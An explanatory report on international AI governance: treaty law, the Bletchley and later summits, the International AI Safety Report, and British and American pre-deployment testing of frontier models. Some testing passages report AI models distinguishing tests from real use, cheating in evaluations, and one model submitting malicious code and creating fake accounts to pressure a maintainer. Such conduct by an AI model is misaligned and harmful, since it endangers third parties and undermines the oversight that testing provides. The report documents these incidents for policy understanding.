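# International AI summits and treaties from Bletchley to the Council of Europe convention: what they have produced

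## What treaties, declarations and pledges bind their signatories to do

International AI governance consists of the agreements, meetings and institutions through which governments try to manage artificial intelligence across borders. Most of it dates from 2023 or later. In 2023 Britain held the first of a series of AI summits, at Bletchley Park, and the G7 group of large industrial democracies issued a code of conduct for companies that build advanced AI. In 2024 sixteen companies made safety promises at a second summit in Seoul, and the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened a treaty on AI for signature. The United Nations has since created a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI.

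Most of what the AI summits and treaty negotiations have produced is voluntary. The signatures on these texts have very different legal weight, though press reports tend to say simply that countries or companies "signed" them. A minister who signs a summit declaration usually takes on no legal duty, while one who signs a treaty takes on a small duty at first, and any larger duties come later.

### Treaties, declarations, codes and pledges

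A treaty is a written agreement between states, or between states and international organisations, that binds its parties in international law. The rules on treaties come largely from the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which covers agreements between states whatever their title. A companion convention of 1986 deals with treaties to which international organisations are parties, which matters for AI because the European Union signs treaties in its own name. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, a written agreement is a treaty only if its parties intended to create legal rights and duties.

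A treaty binds only those that consent to it. Companies are not parties to treaties of this kind, so a treaty affects an AI developer only through the laws and regulators of a country that has joined. Under the Vienna Convention, each party must perform a treaty in good faith once it is in force and cannot use its domestic law to justify a failure to do so. If a party breaches the treaty, the others can protest, negotiate and, if the breach is serious enough, suspend or end the treaty. A court can rule on the dispute only if the states concerned have accepted its authority. Many treaties do not provide for a court, including the Council of Europe's AI convention, which leaves disputes to negotiation or any other peaceful means the parties choose.

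At the AI summits, a declaration is a joint statement by governments that creates no legal duty. The title alone does not determine whether a text is binding. Britain and China's 1984 Joint Declaration on Hong Kong is a treaty, while the 1992 Rio Declaration is a statement of aspirations. According to the United Nations guide, governments often choose the word "declaration" to signal that they do not intend to bind themselves. Occasionally a non-binding text becomes binding, as parts of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights did by becoming customary law (rules that bind states because states follow them as law), but that took decades and wide agreement. A government that ignores an ordinary summit declaration faces only criticism from the other signatories.

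A code of conduct lists recommended practices. The G7's code is odd in that governments wrote it and companies are supposed to follow it, yet it creates no legal obligations between them. A company that departs from such a code risks embarrassment, but only if someone notices, so the code's effect depends largely on whether companies report what they do.

A company pledge is a public promise backed only by the company's reputation with customers, staff, investors and the governments that might otherwise regulate it. The company usually decides what the pledge means, and it can rewrite the policy that carries it out. Governments sometimes host the signing and publish the text, as they did in Seoul, which makes it politically harder to back out but adds no legal penalty.

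### Why a signed treaty may bind nobody yet

States normally join a treaty in stages. Negotiators first agree a final text. Governments then sign it, which endorses the text and shows that they mean to carry on. Each government next seeks whatever approval its own constitution demands, often a vote in parliament, and then ratifies: it formally tells the other parties that it consents to be bound. Even then the treaty has no force until it meets the conditions for entry into force written into its own text, which for a treaty with many members usually means a minimum number of ratifications. (Some treaties, mostly routine ones between two countries, skip ratification and bind on signature.)

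The AI convention shows how long the gap between signing and ratification can be. A Council of Europe committee of ministers adopted the text on 17 May 2024, and it opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September. Ten signed that day, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. By October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* entry listed 21 signatories and one ratification. The European Union ratified on 15 May 2026, after the European Parliament had approved the convention by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

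The convention can enter into force only after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe member states (Council of Europe, 2024, Article 30). The European Union's ratification counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU is not a member state. The convention therefore needs four more ratifications, including three from member states such as Norway, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It would then enter into force on the first day of the month following a three-month wait. If these conditions were met on 10 January 2027, the convention would enter into force on 1 May, but only for those that had ratified it, not for countries that had only signed.

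Under the Vienna Convention, a state that has ratified a treaty not yet in force is a "contracting State" and becomes a "party" only when the treaty enters into force for it. The Council of Europe uses "party" more loosely on its website, which already lists the European Union under "Parties".

A state that has signed a treaty but not yet ratified it must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. It does not yet have to carry out the treaty's terms. A signatory of the AI convention, for example, need not yet give people the complaint procedures that the convention describes.

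### Four terms from AI policy

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write software, summarise a contract and answer questions about chemistry, unlike a system built for one job, such as reading X-rays. Models that were at the frontier in 2023 are well behind it in 2026, so a promise about "frontier AI" covers a changing list of models and perhaps of companies.

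A *safety framework* is a company's published plan for measuring severe risks from its models and acting on the results. It typically names the dangers the company will test for, such as models helping people make biological weapons or carry out large cyberattacks, and the protections it will add if the tests reveal those dangers. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its own the Preparedness Framework. The company writes the plan, runs most of the tests and judges the results, unless it has agreed to involve outsiders.

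A *risk threshold* is the level at which a company or government says a risk would be intolerable unless reduced. One threshold might be that a model gives a person with no scientific training substantial help in making a known biological weapon. Without a test for what counts as "substantial", whoever set the threshold can decide after the fact that the model has not reached it.

An *AI safety institute* is a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. In 2025 Britain's became the AI Security Institute and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Their work includes pre-deployment testing, in which an outside body examines a model before its developer releases it. The British institute began without any legal power to demand a model, so it could test only those that developers agreed to share.

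### Output, follow-through and effect

Every agreement of this kind can be judged on its output, follow-through and effect, but people often judge one as if it settled the others. *Output* is the text or body the agreement produced, such as a new safety institute. *Follow-through* is whether those who made promises kept them, for example whether companies hand over the models they said they would. *Effect* is any change in behavior that would not have happened without the promise, such as a company delaying a release or fixing a fault because of the institute's tests.

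A hypothetical company, Larkfield, has published a safety report with each of its last six models. At a summit, it promises to publish one with every new model. Over the next year it releases three models, each with a report. Larkfield has kept its promise, but the promise added no reports because the company was going to publish them anyway.

Suppose a rival, Osier, has never published a report and has no plans to. It signs the same pledge, then releases four models and publishes reports on only two of them. Osier has broken its promise half the time, but the pledge has produced two reports that would not otherwise exist. A scorecard of kept promises would put Larkfield far ahead, even though the pledge had more effect on Osier.

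In real cases, nobody can observe what a company would have done without the pledge. A researcher can compare a company's conduct before and after it signed, or compare signatories with companies that didn't sign, but both comparisons can easily mislead. They can overstate the pledge's effect, because the companies most willing to sign may already be doing what it asks, and new laws or pressure from customers may arrive in the same months. They can also understate it. If competition would have led Larkfield to stop publishing and the pledge kept it going, Larkfield's conduct would look unchanged even though the pledge had a real effect. Follow-through is therefore much easier to measure than effect, and there is far more evidence about it.

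### Timeline, October 2023 to June 2027

The dates of the first three summits come from *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) by ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications. The New Delhi dates come from Rediff's *Switzerland to Host 2027 Global AI Summit in Geneva* (2026), and the dates of the next meeting come from *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) by BAKOM, the Swiss communications office. The UN dialogue opened in Geneva with participants from more than 170 countries, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026).

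| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | G7 leaders issue the Hiroshima code of conduct |
| 1–2 November 2023 | First AI summit, Bletchley Park |
| 21 March 2024 | UN General Assembly adopts its first resolution devoted to AI |
| 17 May 2024 | Council of Europe adopts the text of its AI convention |
| 21–22 May 2024 | Seoul summit; 16 companies make the Frontier AI Safety Commitments |
| 5 September 2024 | Council of Europe convention opens for signature |
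| 10–11 February 2025 | Paris summit |
| 26 August 2025 | UN General Assembly creates a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI |
| 16–20 February 2026 | New Delhi summit |
| 15 May 2026 | European Union ratifies the Council of Europe convention |
| 6 July 2026 | First UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance opens in Geneva |
| 21–22 June 2027 | Geneva summit (planned) |

### Why governments began with voluntary instruments

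The most obvious reason to choose a declaration over a treaty is speed. The British government announced its summit on 7 June 2023 and had a joint declaration less than five months later. The Council of Europe began work on its convention in 2019, and the first signatures came five years later. A declaration also doesn't need a vote in any parliament, which makes it easier to bring in governments that distrust one another or doubt they could get a treaty ratified at home.

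Governments also knew rather little in 2023 about what to require. The companies had the models, the test results and most of the people able to interpret them. Rules fixed then might have become outdated, and treaties are hard to change. An amendment to the Council of Europe convention takes effect only after every party has accepted it, while a company can revise its safety framework quickly. The main argument for starting with pledges is therefore that they apply to companies directly and quickly, and let everyone learn what works before a legislature makes it compulsory.

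Critics object to this ease of revision. A promise without a penalty holds only while it is easy to keep. Suppose a developer has agreed to outside testing, the tests need another two months, and a competitor is about to release a stronger model. The promise was made for this situation, but only the risk to its reputation deters the developer from breaking it. A company that never signed has an advantage over one that did. The signatories also help to write the text, which favours promises close to what they already do. Even fairly modest promises have not all been kept. ITU cites a civil society tracker that found only six of the 16 Seoul companies had fully met their commitments by the February 2025 deadline.

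Much of the disagreement is about whether voluntary promises lead to laws or delay them. Some broken promises are tolerable if the promises become the basis for laws, and the European Union and California have since turned parts of these promises into legal duties. But if governments cite the promises as a reason not to legislate, the delay does harm that is hard to measure.

A binding text does not always demand more than a voluntary one. The Seoul companies promised to publish a particular kind of document by a set date, and anyone could check whether they had. Article 16 of the Council of Europe convention requires each party to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government that makes the assessment and concludes that no ban is needed has complied. It can also leave the convention without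 giving a reason, on three to four months' notice.

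## The Bletchley summit of 2023 and the scientific report it began

The AI summits began with a declaration that required little of the governments that agreed to it. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, called the Bletchley meeting to agree on the next steps for frontier AI safety. In a speech on 26 October 2023, he argued that better chips and more computing power were advancing AI at unprecedented speed, and that countries had to address its risks to gain its benefits. Participants expected considerably more powerful models within a year and thought there was little time to act, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023).

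About 150 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society groups met on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre north of London. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union took part, including China, India, Brazil, every G7 member and three African states (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda). New Zealand endorsed the summit's declaration a year later.

The most unusual result was that China and the United States endorsed the same text. Many participants thought that governments needed to work on frontier AI with countries outside their traditional groupings, whose views and interests differ from their own. The governments released the declaration on the first day, so officials must have settled most of the wording beforehand. That wording largely explains how both countries could accept it. The declaration creates no institution or inspections, and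 it twice allows for "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", which leaves each government free to regulate in its own way. It also leaves out military AI and the trade in advanced chips, where the two countries were rivals. On the second day, some governments and companies agreed to government-led testing of new models, a more concrete step. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) statement lists ten countries and the European Union, but not China.

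### The wording of the Bletchley Declaration

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, covers two groups of risks. The signatories briefly acknowledge many familiar concerns, including bias, privacy, fairness, accountability and deceptive content. They then give a full paragraph to frontier AI, where they worry that people might deliberately misuse powerful models and that models might escape human control by behaving in ways people did not intend. They are "especially concerned" about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and they also mention disinformation. In the most quoted passage, they accept that these models have the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". The American and Chinese governments had not said this in a joint text before.

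The Bletchley Declaration defines the frontier as general-purpose models that match or exceed "today's most advanced models", plus some narrow systems with dangerous abilities. Read literally, "today" means November 2023, so the definition would now cover many ordinary models.

What the governments undertook to do depends on the verbs.

| Wording | What it applies to | What follows for a signatory |
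|---|---|---|
| "affirm", "recognise", "note", "welcome" | The benefits and risks of AI, and work already under way elsewhere | Nothing beyond holding the opinion |
| "encourage" | Companies and others, to be open about how they measure and reduce harmful capabilities | Nothing; the request is to somebody else |
| "our agenda … will focus on" | Shared evidence about risks, and each country's own risk-based policies | Some work on both, of whatever kind the country chooses |
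| "resolve to" | Cooperation, a research network, a global dialogue | Continued participation |
| "look forward to" | Meeting again in 2024 | A second summit |

"Resolve" is the strongest of these verbs, and the signatories use it four times, never with a deadline, a budget or a way to tell whether a government has done what it resolved to do. In the key sentence on frontier risks, governments resolve to cooperate to "identify, understand and as appropriate act", where the condition applies only to acting. The phrases "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" occur five times in a text of about two pages.

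So a government could honour the declaration by attending meetings and funding some research. The signatories met again in Seoul in May 2024. The most concrete promise was to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, because readers can check whether a document resulted and judge it.

### The safety policies companies published beforehand

Britain also asked seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) to set out their safety policies in writing under nine headings. The policies were published on 27 October, five days before the summit. The headings included testing for dangerous abilities, protecting a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) from theft, sharing information with governments, and "responsible capability scaling", which called for a safety framework, or "scaling policy". On the same day the government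 published a list of 42 good practices under the same headings, against which the companies' policies could be assessed.

Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues graded the companies' policies within days. Their group of 15 academics, regulation experts and technical researchers gave each policy two points for every practice it met, one for "maybe" and none for a failure. At least two people checked each score. The group converted each policy's total, out of a maximum of 84 points, to a percentage and a letter grade. They did not grade Inflection.

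| Company | Score | Grade | Where it mainly lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | B | Controls on training data; it seems to have read the question as one about user data |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | C | No published scaling policy yet |
| Microsoft | 75% | C | Pointed to OpenAI's unfinished scaling policy |
| OpenAI | 74% | C | Scaling policy announced but not published |
| Amazon | 58% | E | Reporting and information sharing; no commitment to outside audits |
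| Meta | 48% | F | Security of model weights and monitoring of misuse |

A company that earned a "maybe" on all 42 practices would have scored 50%, so the scoring is more generous than it looks. None of the six companies met the practice of inviting outsiders to examine their training data or the practice of preparing to withdraw a model quickly in a worst case. All six met the practice of doing research to advance AI safety, which suggested to the reviewers that the government had worded it too loosely.

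The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an indefinite halt to work on smarter-than-human AI, used a much harsher standard. In MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023), Nate Soares wrote that no policy was close to adequate and that every company deserved an F, though some deserved a much higher F than others. Soares and a colleague, Matthew Gray, still ranked Anthropic and OpenAI highest and Meta last. The two reviews differ most on Microsoft. It scored a point above OpenAI against the government's list, but Soares and Gray ranked it well below OpenAI, partly because Microsoft never mentioned biological weapons or catastrophes in its answer.

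Both reviews graded documents, and a company with a well-written policy can still have poor practices. Gray gave the example of bug bounties, the rewards companies pay outsiders who find security flaws. One company offered up to $15,000 and another up to $20,000, and it is hard to see what a reviewer should conclude from the difference. Soares wanted independent risk assessors, similar to a panel of actuaries, so that governments would not have to rely on a company's own account of how cautious it was. The government's nine headings did not include such assessors. Still, the exercise produced written statements of the companies' positions that could be compared, and it showed that only Anthropic had published a scaling policy. It is unknown whether the request led any company to change its conduct.

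### Objections at the time, and the organisers' answers

The guest list drew complaints. Most of the world's governments had no place at the summit, and neither did most of the people who live with AI systems but do not build or study them. Ministers told the UK Parliament that they had gathered views from hundreds of British stakeholders beforehand, and the summit's summary lists preparatory events with the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute and the trade body TechUK. Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and other partners also announced an £80 million programme for AI in Africa. These measures only partly answer the complaints, because consulting people before a meeting does not give them a say over the text.

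Others objected to the attention paid to distant risks. The Academy of Medical Sciences' *A joint statement on the AI Safety Summit* asked governments to deal with AI's immediate effects on lives and livelihoods as well as longer-term existential risk. The organisers replied that the two did not exclude each other. According to the UK government, participants wanted current harms such as election disinformation, crime and discrimination tackled with the same energy as risks from frontier AI. But the summit's concrete products, the testing plan and the scientific report, were both about frontier AI.

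The organisers hardly disputed that the summit had produced nothing binding. They presented it as a first meeting that could not resolve everything, and they recorded stricter proposals for later summits to consider. Several participants thought that voluntary commitments would eventually need to be backed by law. Some suggested that governments should presume a model dangerous until its developer had shown otherwise, at least above a certain level of capability. Others proposed government tests early in training, limits on how often a system may fail, and an infallible off-switch for AI in critical infrastructure. The participants adopted none of these proposals at Bletchley. Soares's list for governments went much further and included limits on the computing power that laboratories may use and central monitoring of AI chips.

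### Who writes the scientific report, and how governments comment

On 2 November Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist and winner of the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, to lead a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI. The commission in the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) was narrow. Bengio's team would summarise existing research, produce no new material and make no policy or regulatory recommendations. Britain would provide the secretariat. (Mexico is on the list of countries that supported the report, though not on the declaration's.)

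Governments can comment on the report through an expert panel but cannot veto it. Each participating country nominates a panel member, as do the European Union and the United Nations. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules for the interim report and the first full one. Under these rules, the panel met at least twice during drafting to comment, and Bengio decided if its members could not agree. Members then saw a near-final version and could have any remaining disagreement printed in a footnote or an appendix. Bengio also chose the writers and made the final decision on scope.

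At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, by contrast, representatives of 195 governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line, and a report usually takes five to seven years. Governments find it hard to disown a text they have approved so closely. The AI report lacks that political weight but can be published faster, which seems the right choice because a five-year-old account of AI would be close to useless.

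For the 2026 edition, more than 30 writers, led by Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl under Bengio, drafted the text and sent early chapters to outside specialists. A combined draft then went to the government nominees, a group of senior academics, and reviewers from civil society and industry. The industry reviewers came from 18 companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The writers decided which comments to accept. Press releases describe the report as "backed by" more than 30 countries, which slightly overstates the governments' support, because they nominated advisers and each edition carries a disclaimer that its contents do not necessarily represent any government's views.

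The ban on recommendations protects the report from arguments over regulation, but findings can be hard to separate from advice. The 2026 edition concludes that several layers of safeguards protect more robustly than one. This is a finding about evidence, but a minister could fairly read it as advice.

### From the interim report to the 2026 edition

The interim report, which Bengio (2024) chaired, came out in May 2024, in time for the Seoul summit. Ireland's nominee dissented, calling its general tone "excessively negative". In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) called the report the most significant step so far towards a global understanding of the risks from advanced AI, but listed several weaknesses. It covered risks and left out benefits. Only a few dozen countries took part, mostly rich ones, and Britain alone had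 set the procedures. The writers also could not use classified or proprietary data. The lack of proprietary data matters a great deal because companies hold much of the best evidence about their own models, and the report can draw only on what they choose to publish.

The first full report followed on 29 January 2025, about a month later than planned and shortly before the Paris summit. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained that they were adding shorter "Key Updates" because an annual report was too slow. They published the first on 15 October 2025 and the second, on risk management and technical safeguards, on 25 November, according to PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025).

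The second full edition appeared on 3 February 2026, before the New Delhi summit. It dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2025 edition had covered, and concentrated on risks that arise at the frontier of AI. It left the wider questions partly to the UN's new scientific panel, which Bengio also co-chairs (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). The new edition therefore said less than the 2025 one about some of the present harms that critics in 2023 had said were neglected. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a paper from November, still cited the February edition.

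The report does not yet have a permanent host. In January 2025 the UK government promised to run its secretariat until countries agreed on a long-term international host. A year later Britain's AI Security Institute was still running it, together with Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montreal.

### What the 2026 edition found

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) organise their findings around what they call the "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly, while evidence about its harms arrives slowly. A government that acts early may entrench a useless rule, but one that waits for proof may act too late.

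The International AI Safety Report described gold-medal performance on International Mathematical Olympiad questions. It also found that coding agents could reliably finish some tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. Its evidence predates December 2025, and newer models can now reliably finish much longer coding tasks. The report called performance "jagged" because systems that answered expert science questions could still miscount the objects in a picture.

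The evidence of misuse had grown firmer. Criminals and state-linked groups were using AI in real cyberattacks, and in one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. The evidence on biological weapons is indirect but still worrying. Several developers released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. Nobody knows how much the difficulty of getting materials and doing laboratory work would still hinder an attacker.

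Perhaps the most awkward finding for the plans made at Bletchley was that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests. A model might therefore look safe in the laboratory and behave differently after release. The report judged that the systems of the time were not yet capable enough to cause a "loss of control", in which AI operates outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, but that they were improving in relevant skills such as working autonomously.

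Early studies found no effect on total employment but some signs of weaker demand for junior workers in AI-exposed occupations such as writing. According to the report, 12 companies published or updated a safety framework in 2025.

The strength of the evidence varies a lot. The report cites documented cases for AI-generated media and cyberattacks, but for risks from future systems it relies on modelling, theory and controlled experiments, and marks these as uncertain.

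### Whether officials rely on it

Officials promote the report. British and Indian ministers wrote forewords to the 2026 edition, and Australia's industry department summarises it on a web page, *International AI safety report 2026* (2025), last updated in June 2026. But this promotion is weak evidence of use, because the panel's terms of reference, in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* membership list, already commit members to share and promote the findings at home.

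*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is a better example. Its organisers circulated research proposals from the report and other recent work to scientists, companies and government representatives, to find priorities they could agree on. Even here the influence is not wholly independent, since Bengio sat on the steering committee.

Clear cases of a law or regulation that rests on the report are much harder to find. They would also be hard to recognise, because the report summarises published research, and a legislator who acts on one of its findings could have learned it from the original papers. The report's most plausible effect is on what officials from different countries take for granted when they start to negotiate, but nobody has measured that.

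Such an effect depends on the important governments staying involved, and the United States has stepped back. The 2025 edition named the US Department of Commerce, but the 2026 panel has no American nominee. Bengio confirmed that the United States had commented on drafts and then declined to back the final version. It is unclear whether it objected to the contents or was withdrawing from international agreements and bodies more generally, as when it left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January 2026. China still has a nominee on the panel.

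## The promise to let governments test models before release

Besides the scientific report, the Bletchley summit produced an agreement that governments should take part in testing new models before companies release them. Rishi Sunak said that until then only the developers had tested their models for safety, and that "we shouldn't rely on them to mark their own homework", according to Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023). Three years later, government testers in London and Washington examine some of the most capable models before public release. The terms of this testing have changed several times, mostly out of public view.

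### What the participants agreed on 2 November 2023

Nine companies, counting Google and Google DeepMind as one, joined the governments in the session on testing. They included Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Britain, as chair, published a statement in which the participants "recognised the importance" of bringing governments and developers together to test the next generation of models, both before and after release, for risks to national security, safety and society.

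In the statement, developers accepted a responsibility to "devise and conduct" their own safety tests. Governments recognised an "increasing role" in ensuring that someone outside the company also tests models, and a private contractor could do that testing. Governments also planned to share results with other countries where a model would be used, if they could do so "safely, securely and appropriately". The statement does not contain the word "access", and no company promised to hand over a model. The participants set no minimum time for testing and no procedure for a model that does badly.

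Each government's role covered models "developed within their countries", a phrase that mattered a great deal later. Most of the companies present were American, so on a strict reading the US government was mainly responsible for arranging outside tests, and Britain was to help where "appropriate". The UK government nevertheless presented the agreement as a move away from leaving safety judgements solely to companies, and the British institute set out to test American models from the beginning.

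### Two institutes and their new names

At the summit, Britain launched its AI Safety Institute within the government's science and technology department. Its first task, according to the UK government, was to have tests ready for the models due in 2024. Vice President Kamala Harris had announced an American institute a day earlier. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, counted the two institutes among the summit's main tangible results. The American institute sits within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency with no general power to regulate companies.

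The British and American institutes both dropped "safety" from their names in 2025. In February Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced the AI Security Institute, which would focus on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on disputes about free speech. Kyle also said that the institute's work would not change. The American change in June went further. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and gave the new Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) the extra job of resisting foreign rules that burden American technology. That job makes CAISI a less natural partner for the British institute than the agency Harris had announced. But both institutes kept testing models, and the American one later expanded its testing.

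### The slow start in 2024

In April 2024 Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not yet given the British institute early access to their new models, and that only Google DeepMind had come close. Meta's Nick Clegg said that companies could not jump through hoops in every jurisdiction and that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said testing before release was a nice idea but very difficult to carry out. These logistical complaints were reasonable, but the companies could have raised them before Sunak announced the agreement.

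Access improved within months. Anthropic gave the British institute Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release that June. Later in the year the AI Security Institute wrote that it had carried out "several pre-deployment tests", without listing the models, and had begun joint testing with the American institute. In August the American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. The two institutes then published joint reports on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and on OpenAI's o1 in December. Both reports appeared after the models had gone on sale.

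### What a test involves

Developers frequently give the testers models with safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. This lets the testers learn what a model could do if someone got round its safeguards, which may be much worse than what an ordinary customer would see.

Some tests measure how a model behaves rather than what it can do. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute gave unreleased versions of two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, simulated work inside an AI company and watched whether they sabotaged safety research.

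The clearest published numbers come from the cyberattack tests of Mythos Preview. Anthropic had announced the model in April 2026 but considered it too powerful for general release. On 13 April the British institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete its simulated cyberattack. The model also succeeded in almost three-quarters of cases on a group of other tasks that no model could do before April 2025, according to MLex's *Claude Mythos a 'step up' from previous AI models, UK regulator finds* (2026).

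A month later the testers tried a newer version on two "cyber ranges", which are simulated computer networks that a model has to break into and work its way through. It finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

Ten attempts are a small sample. If the attempts are independent, a standard 95% interval puts the true success rate between 31% and 83% on the first range, and between 11% and 60% on the second. These intervals overlap too much to establish that Cooling Tower is harder for this model. The results do show that the model can finish both ranges, which matters more for security than the exact rate because an attacker can try again. At a success rate of 30%, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is 1 − 0.7⁵, or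 about 83%.

Whether to release the model also depends on how well its safeguards work, who would get access, and how closely the simulated networks resemble real ones. The AI Security Institute has been working to make the networks more realistic. Its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes tests on a new range called Zero Energy, a company network with no deliberately planted way in, whose design had passed a security review. Both OpenAI models broke into it with their cyber safeguards switched off.

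Testing has its own hazards. The AI Security Institute found models cheating in its evaluations, which can make a score unreliable, whether high or low. In July 2026, models under test took actions against real people unconnected to the tests. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer into accepting it. The institute said that no harm resulted and has since tightened its containment. Companies might still hesitate to give outsiders access to unreleased models, and outside testers might hesitate to accept it.

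### The American agreements and the order of June 2026

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, and specialists from other parts of government can take part. NIST did not announce a minimum testing period or a right for CAISI to publish its findings. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described a sharp change for an administration that had put speed first to beat China.

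President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 four weeks later. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), agencies had 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. It works in three steps:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model in development is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides, using a classified test of the model's cyber abilities.
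2. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days.
3. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners" who get the model early, partly so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The order's 30 days run up to the model's release to other trusted partners, which may come earlier than the public release that news reports usually describe as the end point. The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer who offers three is within the terms. An earlier draft had allowed 90, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The threshold concerns only cyber abilities, so a model that was unremarkable at hacking but very good at biology might not be covered. The Bletchley participants had wanted tests for a much wider range of dangers.

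The order says that it does not authorise compulsory licensing, but within two weeks the government had used export controls to take two models off the market. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreigners access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company disabled both for everyone (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had added safeguards (Washington Examiner, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*). Anthropic had also agreed to report security risks and to work with the government on how it releases future models. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic did not do so (Cybersecurity News, 2026).

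In the same month, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called it the first time the American government had asked a company to restrict a model before launch. GPT-5.6 came out on 9 July after OpenAI and the government had worked closely on it, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026).

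A bad test result cannot formally stop a release in Britain or the United States. The British institute can only report its findings and advise. In the United States a company may decline a request, but it now knows that Commerce can force a model off the market within a day. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. That seems about right for the largest American developers, although the White House still describes it as voluntary. The pressure behind the arrangement comes from export law and alarm about hacking. Trump's order does not mention Bletchley, and the 2023 agreement probably had little to do with it.

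### Who tests first

The revival of American testing soon caused trouble for the British institute. In September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a set of American organisations but not to the institute. According to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026), this was the first time the institute had been left out of testing an Anthropic model before release. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) described the exclusion as the company's choice and reported fears in Britain that only Washington would review frontier models from then on.

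A different explanation emerged two weeks later. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), citing accounts in Politico and Bloomberg, reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the British institute until American officials had tested them. An administration official said the aim was to secure American systems before partners saw the models, and also gave a simpler reason, that "they're American companies". Anthropic said only that it was working with the government to widen access.

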